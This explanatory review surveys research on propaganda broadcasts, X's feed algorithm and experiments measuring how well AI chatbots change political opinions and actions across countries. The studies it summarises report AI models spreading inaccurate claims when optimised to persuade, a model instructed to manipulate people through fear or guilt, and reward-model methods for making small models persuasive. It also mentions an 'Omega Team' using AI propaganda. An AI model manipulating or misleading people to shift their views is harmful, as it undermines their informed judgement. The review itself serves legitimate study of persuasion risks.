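### Russian television across the Ukrainian border

A second study of this kind, *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018), examined whether Russian television affected votes in Ukraine. Russian analogue signals cross the border, but because of the terrain some settlements receive them clearly while their neighbours receive nothing. The study compared such settlements in the presidential and parliamentary elections of 2014, held soon after Russia annexed Crimea and while a Russian-backed separatist conflict was growing in the east. It combined precinct results with a survey of what individuals watched, what they thought and how they voted.

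The broadcasts more easily swayed voters in places that had backed pro-Russian candidates in the past. Voters already opposed to Russia either kept their views or turned further against it. Because the area near the border had historically leaned towards pro-Russian candidates, the broadcasts raised support for opponents of the new government overall. The survey showed that viewers' attitudes had changed, so the channels did more than get existing sympathisers to the polls.

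This is better evidence of a backlash than the German case in one respect, because past votes measure prior leanings much more directly than a medieval massacre does. But it comes from a country under attack by the broadcaster, where hostile viewers had unusually good reasons for distrust. It is unclear whether a message with a less conspicuous sender would cause a backlash.

### One message or many

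An invented example shows what this means for a broadcaster who sends one message everywhere. Suppose it raises support by 6 points among sympathisers and lowers it by 3 points among opponents. If p is the share of sympathisers, the net effect is

6p − 3(1 − p)

which is zero when p is one third. In a country where 60% of people are sympathetic, the broadcaster gains 2.4 points. Where only 20% are, the same programme costs 1.2 points. A uniform message aimed at many peoples would help its sender in some countries and hurt them in others, and in most it would push the two camps further apart.

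The simplest form of tailoring is to say nothing where the audience is hostile. The German and Ukrainian studies support this, but it only avoids losses. To win over opponents, the broadcaster would need a different message, and neither study shows whether one would have worked, because nobody tried it. If Adena and colleagues are right that listeners thought less of the regime for saying things they knew were false, translation and local detail would not be enough. The broadcaster would have to drop the claims this audience could recognise as false, or hide behind a source the audience already trusted, as the Omega Team does when it buys each faction's favourite channel.

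Rebutting propaganda may entrench divisions, as propaganda itself can. In *This Is What Russian Propaganda Really Does To People*, published by the Ukrainian outlet Hromadske, Peisakhin argued that directly countering biased Russian coverage could be counterproductive because such coverage tends to entrench existing divisions.

All of these broadcasters sent the same programme to every home in range, and none could answer a listener who objected. A chatbot can tailor what it says to each person and reply to objections, so the backlash may be partly a weakness of broadcasting. But radio in the 1930s had far fewer competitors for people's attention than a chatbot has. Each study also covers only one country, so comparing them is risky. NTV's larger effect on votes than Fox News's could be due to the channel, the country or the election. Every estimate also depends on a comparison with places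 the medium did not reach, and researchers would have no such places if one owner controlled what a whole country heard.

### Switching X's feed on and off

Social media feeds are closer to chatbots than broadcasts are, because they choose different material for each person. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023 without the company's involvement. X then offered a chronological feed, which showed the latest posts from accounts the user followed, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. The researchers paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey.

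Of these people, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed. Those the researchers switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological one to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. On an index of all the policy and news questions, they were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Their party loyalties and their feelings about the other party did not change.

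The other 3,759 had already been using the algorithm. Moving half of them to the chronological feed produced no significant change in any of these attitudes. This group was three times as large as the first, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the result. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election also found no political effect when researchers switched the algorithm off.

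Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the difference. The algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear and posts from news organisations 58% less likely. People newly exposed to it began following more conservative activists. On a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher for these users than for people who had never switched. So turning the algorithm off leaves much of its influence in place.

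However, nobody in the experiment went through both changes. The people whose views moved had already chosen the chronological feed before it began, and they were older, whiter and better educated than the other participants. Reweighting the sample for these differences didn't alter the result, but people who deliberately avoid an algorithm may also react to it differently in ways no survey recorded. To show that opinions stay shifted, researchers would have to turn the algorithm on and then off for the same people.

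People's prior political leanings seem to have mattered here too. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats, Republicans and Independents alike, but Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample is too small to be sure that the groups responded differently, but the pattern resembles the one in Germany and Ukraine, except that there was no backlash.

The experiment does not show that anyone intended this slant. Elon Musk had bought the platform more than six months earlier, but a study of Twitter's feed when the company introduced the algorithm in 2016 had already found that it favoured right-wing content. The algorithm also picked posts with nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so it may have spread conservative activists' posts mainly because people reacted to them.

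## Experiments on how strongly AI changes minds

In a June 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, compared how well chatbots and some of the most skilled human persuaders they could hire change people's minds. They ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

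### AI against expert persuaders

Three of the four experiments worked like the bridge-toll example. Participants discussed British policy proposals with an AI system or a human persuader for up to ten exchanges, while a comparison group talked to ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person.

Five groups of people competed against the AI. The random laypeople were ordinary Prolific workers. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 workers in a separate persuasion tournament. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international debating competition, and four were world champions. Forty-three of these debaters later competed again after coaching, as a separate group. The professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, and the typical canvasser had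 held about 10,000 conversations with the public.

The four best persuaders in every group except the random laypeople won between £250 and £1,000. Selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, averaging £8 to £10, which was larger the closer their persuasive effect came to the AI's. The debaters also chose the policies they expected to argue best.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Average effect, in points |
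|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Saw the issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | – | Instructions to supply facts and evidence | 12.9 |

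The AI outperformed the elite debaters by 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1), and no individual human matched its average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

The coaching tool let debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. When debaters are compared only with the AI in the same experiment, the gap was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it. Only about half of that narrowing came from the debaters, whose gain of 1.0 point could easily be chance. The rest came from the AI doing slightly worse in the second experiment.

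Limiting the AI's message length and speed made much more difference. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. This gives such limits some appeal as a safeguard. But an AI that only ties with coached champions could still persuade many people, because its operator can run many conversations at once.

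The chat interface may have exaggerated the gap. The human persuaders couldn't paste in text or type while waiting for a reply, both of which a canvasser could do outside the experiment. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, so the result may not hold for a friend or a family doctor.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Eighteen canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity, so the decision involved real money, but a very small amount. On average, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the comparison group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

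### Why earlier experiments found a tie

These results differ from the evidence available a year earlier. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI was more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. If participants' answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference would be half a point.

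The seven studies used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in seven of their twelve comparisons participants read a single message instead of holding a conversation. Their results varied far more than chance would produce. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for model, topic and format together, conversations did much better than single messages, though they warned that twelve estimates are too few to make such an analysis reliable.

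A much larger experiment gives better evidence that AI persuades more through conversation than through a written message. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) assigned 76,977 UK adults to talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 policy positions, or to a comparison group. Some participants only read a 200-word message. GPT-4o's message moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation added 3.6. So AI probably tied with humans in the early studies partly because those studies tested it in its weaker format.

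### How much the AI tells people

The *Science* experiment also compared persuasion strategies by randomly giving the model one of eight sets of instructions in each conversation. Telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points, while telling it to supply plenty of facts and evidence produced 10.6. Instructions based on moral appeals, or on deep canvassing, a technique in which the persuader listens and exchanges personal experiences, did worse than the simple instruction.

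Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the fact-checkable claims in the conversations. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all the versions of the AI they tested, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

The June 2026 study supports the same conclusion. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effects, and after adjusting for it, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference between AI and people. Slowing the AI down lowered participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were by about 12 points, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of how well the AI understood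 them.

At 0.3 points per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 7.5 points, but the effect fell by 4.2. The two studies may have counted claims differently, though diminishing returns from additional claims would also explain the smaller drop. The researchers changed the AI's speed and the length of its messages together, so they can't tell how much each mattered.

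It is also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that a longer list is more likely to include the one argument a given person finds convincing, or that people take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The last possibility comes close to manipulation, because it would work even on people who never weighed the claims. Participants were poor judges of accuracy, since the share of their partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether they felt lied to. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones.

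*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence against the information explanation. Chen, Kalla and Le gave seven models the same information instructions that had worked best in the *Science* experiment and found no overall gain over a plain instruction to persuade. The information instructions raised the effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but lowered it from 20.4 to 11.0 for GPT-5.

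Another model then rated 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers did not change opinions more. Opinion change was most strongly associated with urging people to do something outside the chat, such as calling their state representative. The opinion change could have come first, since a chatbot may suggest such action only once someone already seems convinced.

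Newer models may supply so much information unprompted that the instruction adds little, though that wouldn't explain why it made GPT-5 less persuasive. There is strong evidence that AI is more persuasive when it writes more and faster, because an experiment directly changed length and speed. The evidence that facts make AI persuasive is weaker, since nobody randomly varied the number of facts while holding everything else constant.

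### Who can build a persuasive model

If only the largest models were persuasive, the few companies able to train them would have an advantage nobody else could match. In the *Science* experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much size matters by giving models of very different sizes the same conversational training. Across all the models, they found that a tenfold increase in the computation used for the original training added about 1.6 points to the persuasive effect.

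The later training that turns a model into a chatbot mattered more than the model's size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. The newer one was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Using 56,283 conversations, with participants' opinions before and after, they trained a second model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This added 2.3 points to the openly available models' effect of 7.3 points, but only about 0.6 points to the effect of the commercial models. Fine-tuning models to copy the most persuasive conversations gave no significant gain.

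With this method, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This is evidence against the fear that a few companies will monopolise persuasion. Records of which conversations changed people's minds may be harder to get than a capable model. The UK AI Security Institute does not share most of the transcripts from the June 2026 study, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

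Chen and colleagues tested models from four companies on two American questions, whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. They measured the share of people on the chatbot's side afterwards, so a point here means one person in a hundred. In the first of their two experiments, chatbots arguing for the tuition proposal raised support by 20.3 points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, chatbots raised opposition by 13.6 points. The video failed to play in that part of the experiment, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting a result from an earlier study. The chatbots also had more of people's time, since the videos lasted a minute at most and the typical conversation ran to seven exchanges and more than 600 words from the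 chatbot.

In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average effect of 18.7 points, GPT-5 15.6, Gemini 3 14.7 and Grok 4 11.8. The margins of error on these averages overlap, but a Claude model came first on both issues in both experiments, and Grok came last in three of the four comparisons. A persuader who could use any model would therefore gain several points by choosing the most persuasive one. The models almost never refused to argue their assigned side.

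### The cost in accuracy

In the *Science* experiment, a fact-checking model rated 81% of the 466,769 claims that the AI models made as more accurate than not. The researchers had tested the fact-checking model against professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made the AI models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o received the information instructions, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was also about 13 points less accurate overall than the older GPT-4o.

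The models' persuasiveness does not seem to have come from false claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior researcher on the paper, suspects that a model pushed to supply more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

The researchers also estimated that combining the best model, instructions, training and personal data would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. With this combination, 30% of the claims were inaccurate. A campaign that aimed only to persuade as many people as possible could therefore spread a lot of false information without meaning to.

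### From opinions to actions

Changing people's answers on a 0 to 100 scale is only useful to a politician if it changes what those people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had models try to persuade 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and asylum seekers' right to work. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

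In the first experiment, people who talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about a neutral topic. They also gave the organisation 8 pence more of their bonus on average. In the second experiment, where the AI mostly used strategies meant to get people to act, the effect on signing was 19.7 points.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These figures alone are weak evidence that the effects are unrelated. With 15 data points, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the first experiment could have missed a moderate relationship.

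The evidence on the information strategy is more convincing. In the second experiment, it was among the best strategies at changing opinions but the worst at winning signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model mix all the techniques. In the first experiment, information instructions also changed opinions more than other instructions did, without winning more signatures.

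The AI also seems to have changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. A movement could therefore use chatbots to get its sympathisers to act without changing anyone's mind, which could matter a great deal in an election that depends on turnout. But signing a petition takes a minute or two, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the result may not extend to more demanding behaviour.

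### Paid participants and short-lived effects

Paid participants in the *Science* experiment could stop after two exchanges and still receive their fee, yet conversations lasted seven exchanges on average. Many people will therefore keep discussing politics with a chatbot once they have started, but the experiments didn't measure how many would start, and Rand calls getting people to start a high bar.

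Among participants in the June 2026 study who answered the second survey, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. Human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared when the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

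The 1.9-point shift is still informative. If participants had changed their answers only to please the researchers, the shift would be unlikely to show up months later. A lasting shift of almost 2 points is also notable for a chat of about 14 minutes.

There is a little evidence on whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid humans tried to steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz. Claude was more persuasive overall, but its influence weakened over repeated interactions, while the humans' did not. If that is also true of politics, ten conversations with a chatbot would have less than ten times the effect of one.

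Each participant in these political experiments also heard from only one persuader at a time, so the results may apply better to a country where one owner controls the only chatbot people use than to a campaign with rival persuaders.

Participants came from Britain and the United States, and the conversations were in English. Weighting the *Science* sample to match the UK population by age, sex and education barely changed the results, but it can't show how people in Nigeria or Japan would respond. Most of the earlier studies in the meta-analysis also relied on American participants. Only a companion study of voters in the United States, Canada and Poland tested the same kind of persuasion in more than one country.

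### Propaganda fitted to the individual

Many people fear AI propaganda tailored to each person's psychology, partly because of Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy notorious for claiming that it used personal data to target voters in 2016. AI makes such messages cheap to write, but there is little evidence that they work much better than generic ones.

The *Science* experiment tested three ways of personalising the AI. The researchers gave it participants' initial opinions and their reasons for them, trained it on conversations along with nine facts such as age, gender and party, and used the same data to predict which reply would work best on each person. Together, these methods added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no single method added more than a point. A campaign would gain about as much by holding 5% more conversations.

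Smaller studies disagree about whether personalisation makes messages more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, while other large studies found little gain over strong generic messages. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes a similar split. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation appeals in two experiments, and personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in only one of them. Messages personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both, so a persuader with inaccurate data might do better with generic messages.

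Personalisation helps only if people respond very differently to the same argument, and Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that they mostly don't. Another reason it added little may be that any chatbot adapts to what people type, so even the version without personal data answered each participant's own objections. The experiment measured the benefit of knowing more about people than they reveal in conversation, which may be small because they reveal a lot.

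The German and Ukrainian broadcasts had opposite effects on audiences that differed in their loyalty to the broadcaster's cause. British adults discussing domestic policy differ much less, which may explain why the broadcasts seem to contradict the idea that people respond alike. Adapting a message to a country or political camp could therefore increase its effect more than these experiments suggest, even if adapting it further to each person adds little.

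The weak effect of personalisation suggests that limiting personal data would do little to make chatbots less persuasive. A propagandist could use the same good arguments on a whole population, though this would make the campaign easier for outsiders to notice. Personal data may be more useful for choosing whom to target. In the petition experiments, the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed, so a campaign that could identify these people could ask only them to act.

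## Experiments on AI persuasion across countries and cultures

Few experiments have tested whether one AI system can persuade audiences that speak different languages and have different prior leanings. The best evidence comes from three national elections.

### Three elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied 2,306 people before the 2024 US presidential election, 1,530 before Canada's 2025 federal election and 2,118 before Poland's 2025 presidential election. Each participant said which of the two leading candidates they preferred, then had a text conversation with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of the two. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers told the chatbot to be positive, respectful and fact-based, to acknowledge the participant's views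 and to make compelling arguments. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

The researchers compared people who talked to the two opposing chatbots with each other, not with a neutral group. An effect of 3 points for Kamala Harris therefore means that the share of people intending to vote for her was 3 points higher among those who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot than among those who talked to the pro-Trump one.

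| Country | Candidate | Effect on intention to vote for the candidate, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

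Part of each gap comes from the rival chatbot moving people the other way. Comparing people's answers before and after the conversation gives smaller shifts of 2.1 points towards Harris and 5.0 towards Carney, which are still large for one conversation. Fox News raised the Republican vote by less than a point in the towns that could receive it, though that figure is based on actual votes and includes people who never watched.

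Nature Asia reports that the chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already backed the candidate the chatbots promoted, and had a larger effect on people who opposed that candidate. Propaganda broadcasts in Germany and Ukraine, by contrast, worked best on sympathisers and sometimes backfired on opponents. Part of the difference is that someone who already rates a candidate at 95 out of 100 has little room to move up. But the researchers also gave the chatbot different instructions for supporters and opponents, which a broadcaster sending the same programme to every home could not do.

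In the United States, voting intentions shifted by about the same amount in both camps. Lin and colleagues suggest that the chatbots won over some opponents of the candidate they promoted and made some supporters more likely to vote. For example, Trump supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.6 points higher after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot. In Canada, the standard chatbot had no significant effect on likelihood of voting, and in Poland it had an effect only among Trzaskowski's supporters.

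About a third of the US effect remained more than a month later, according to the journal's file of referee reports for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. In Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

In Canada, the researchers told some of the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. The effect for Poilievre fell by 6.9 points, to about 3, which fits the earlier evidence that AI persuades largely by supplying information. Voting intentions for Carney did not change significantly. In Poland, the researchers tested separate versions of the chatbots without facts, without personalisation and without specific arguments, and none differed significantly from the standard version in its effect on voting intentions. The Polish estimates are imprecise, so the study could have missed a moderate loss. Across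 the two countries, the claim that facts are essential has clear support for only one of the four candidates.

In all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. The political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, whose commentary Nature Asia quotes, think that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge, even when the models are told to be truthful. Bias in the fact-checking could also contribute, because an AI system did it, though the researchers tested its ratings. Rand, who also worked on this study, points out in remarks published by AIhub that a case built on accurate claims can still mislead by leaving things out. The Omega Team took this approach with censors, and a fact-checker would find it hard to catch.

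### Why the countries differed

The effects in Canada and Poland were roughly three times as large as those in the United States. The experiments can't show that American culture makes people harder to persuade, because much more than culture differed between the countries.

The obvious alternative explanation is that Americans already knew the candidates. One of the journal's referees noted that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics, and that people often assume opinions of Trump are almost impossible to change. A chatbot has less to tell voters about someone they have watched for ten years. Carney and Nawrocki, by contrast, were new to national electoral politics.

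If familiarity fully explained the results, one might expect chatbots to do best when arguing for the newcomers, but the estimates for Carney and Nawrocki were slightly lower than those for their better-known rivals. This is only weak evidence against the familiarity explanation, because the margins of error are wide and each comparison involves both candidates.

Other differences could matter as much. Poles were choosing among many candidates in the first of two rounds, and Canadians among several parties, so more voters there may have been loosely attached to their choice. The US experiment took place months before the others. Some of its conversations were about the candidates' personalities, and Nature Asia says these were less persuasive than conversations about policy, although the choice of topic made no significant difference to voting intentions. Three countries are too few to separate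 at least four competing explanations.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third read cards with one-sided arguments. Another third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was given a hidden goal but told not to deceive them. The rest talked to the same model with instructions to manipulate them, for instance by appealing to fear or guilt.

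On public policy, 46% of the people who initially disagreed with the position the model was promoting switched sides after talking to the version told not to deceive, compared with 31% of those who read cards instead. Instructing the model to manipulate people raised the share of its messages containing manipulative techniques from 9% to 30%, but did not make the model significantly more effective at changing views on policy.

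Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy, they were more likely to sign a petition or give up part of their bonus for the cause, even though fewer of them had strengthened their original view. These comparisons combined everyone in each country, including people who had only read the cards, so they can't show whether the model's advantage over the cards was larger or smaller in India. Indians may be more willing to sign petitions in general, and giving up part of 180 rupees is a different sacrifice from giving up part of $3.

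The policies differed too. Indians discussed subjects such as replacing farm subsidies with cash payments, while Americans discussed others, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. British and American participants, who share a language and much else, also differed significantly on three of the four policy measures. The choice of topics and how researchers recruited people may be enough to produce national differences, even if culture has no effect.

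### A chatbot with a Chinese label

People's loyalties might also affect how persuasive a message is by shaping their opinion of the speaker. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested this with 403 American adults recruited in April 2026. The study introduced them to a new AI model, described either as DiscoveryAI, from an American company, or as ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o, and only the label differed. The model then spent three rounds arguing against the participant's view on either government surveillance for national security or whether social media makes people stupid.

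On a scale where 100 meant full agreement with the chatbot, the average participant moved from 25 to 36. Some of this movement may not be due to persuasion, because everyone started on the side opposite the chatbot and people who answer a question twice tend to drift towards the middle. Any such drift affects both labels equally. The Chinese label made no significant difference to how far people moved, how often they conceded a point or how much they argued back.

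Participants noticed the label, and the researchers excluded anyone who later couldn't remember it. Before the conversation, people rated the Chinese model about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on benevolence and integrity, but they rated it just as competent. So they seem to have doubted its motives without giving its arguments less weight. People with an inflated and defensive pride in their nation changed their minds less, but this was equally true when they talked to the American chatbot.

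The study was small and could reliably detect only differences between the labels of about 0.28 standard deviations or more. The conversations moved people by 0.59 standard deviations, so the study might have missed a label that made the chatbot a third less persuasive. The evidence that the labels made no difference was also weaker for surveillance than for social media.

Even so, the result weakens the hope that people will reject foreign chatbots on their own. The backlash against Russian television occurred in a country that Russia was attacking, while this chatbot came from an unknown company and discussed topics unrelated to China. A Chinese chatbot that defended Beijing's claims to Taiwan would be a harder test. A government that wanted to persuade foreigners with a chatbot could start with subjects on which its motives seemed irrelevant.

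### Where culture did make a difference

Many designers assume that people trust a chatbot more when it seems human. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 3,500 people who talked to GPT-4o in their own languages about everyday subjects such as food. In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries rated how human the chatbot seemed. The average rating was 4.0 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.3 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

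The second study randomly varied the chatbot's style for 2,400 people in six of these countries. The most human-like version had a name, replied at varying speeds, wrote informally with emojis, behaved warmly and asked friendly questions. Participants then played a game in which they could entrust points to the chatbot. Across all six countries, they entrusted about the same amount to the most human-like version as to the least.

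The average may hide opposite reactions in different countries. In Brazil, the human-like design raised people's stated trust in AI and their wish to use it again. In Japan, the version with the human name and informal tone, but without the added warmth, lowered both. The researchers suggest that Japanese users may find these features inauthentic. Many people would have expected Japanese users to be the most receptive, because of religious traditions that attribute spirits to objects, so the result is a reason not to rely on cultural stereotypes when tailoring AI.

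The results for individual countries are fragile. Each one compares groups of about 100 people, and the study made 108 estimates, covering three designs, six outcomes and six countries. About five of these would look significant by chance alone. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and caution against drawing firm conclusions about any country. They also did not test persuasion. Liu and colleagues found that lower trust in a chatbot's motives did not make it less persuasive, so a style that people in one country dislike might still change their minds.

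A chatbot can also fail because it knows too little about its audience. In *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans*, Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues (2025) had 316 Americans and 289 people from Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua talk in their own languages with Llama, Meta's openly available model, about subjects such as abortion and genetically modified crops. Some talked to a version that presented the range of opinion within a particular country, and others to a version that stuck to one side.

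Americans who enjoyed the conversation that presented several sides showed more empathy for other cultures afterwards, but Latin Americans who enjoyed it did not. The American result is limited evidence that the conversation increased empathy, because it depends entirely on enjoyment and satisfaction, which were not randomly assigned. People who are already curious about other cultures may enjoy such a conversation more.

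Latin American participants were more likely than Americans to label the Llama chatbot disrespectful and ignorant of their culture, even though the researchers had instructed it to represent views from the participants' own countries. One Brazilian compared its answer to an essay for the national school-leaving exam. Llama's developers had trained it mostly on English text, with only about 5% in other languages. Newer models may know more about Brazil. But participants evidently noticed the chatbot's lack of local knowledge despite its fluent Portuguese, and a persuader would need that knowledge to choose arguments that suit the audience.

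### Genetically modified food in China

Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, ran an experiment in Chinese with a Chinese model and Chinese participants. They asked 813 people about genetically modified food, which many in China distrust despite scientific evidence that it is safe. Some of this distrust is political, including the belief that modified crops are a tool of American economic dominance. Participants described their concerns to a chatbot running on DeepSeek-V3, which was instructed to act as an expert on the subject.

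Average attitudes rose from 3.8 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale, or about 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Willingness to buy, eat and share such food rose slightly more. Every participant talked to the chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much of the change the chatbot caused. The sample was young and urban, and 94% had some college education.

The experiment is better evidence about personalisation because it randomly varied what information the chatbot had about each participant. One version had none, another was given demographic facts such as age and education, a third was given how risky the person thought the food was, and a fourth was given both. Only the version with both did significantly better than the one with no information, by 0.19 points, or about 3 points on a 100-point scale. In the British experiments, personalisation added less than half a point.

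The two results may not conflict. The Chinese estimate has a confidence interval of about 0.3 to 6 points on the 100-point scale, and it was the only one of three comparisons to reach significance. The estimated gain was 0.26 points among people who were already less worried about the food and 0.16 among those who were more worried. Xi and colleagues report that the gain came mainly from the less worried group, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

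### Translating and tailoring

Translating a message keeps its argument, while tailoring it to an audience can change the argument. A campaign for a bridge toll could translate a leaflet about traffic jams into Polish, or it could find out that Poles in that city care more about air quality and write a different leaflet. If translation is enough, whoever controls the AI could use one set of arguments everywhere, because any capable model can translate easily. If tailoring makes messages much more persuasive, the controller also needs to understand each audience, and people who know that audience well could compete.

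None of the experiments above compared local arguments with merely translated ones for political persuasion. Lin and colleagues and the DeepMind researchers gave each country its own candidates or policies, so every chatbot made a local case. Villanueva and colleagues came closest, comparing chatbots that represented the participant's own country with chatbots that represented another, but they measured empathy instead of political opinions.

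A limited search found no experiments on political persuasion by AI in Africa, Latin America or the Arab world, and none that compared translated political messages with culturally tailored ones, though unpublished or obscure experiments may exist. For India, it found only the DeepMind study. Nigerians, Egyptians and Brazilians took part in the experiments on human-like design, but the chatbot was not trying to change their opinions. The evidence that AI can persuade across cultures therefore comes mostly from wealthy Western democracies, whose languages and politics also fill much of the models' training data.

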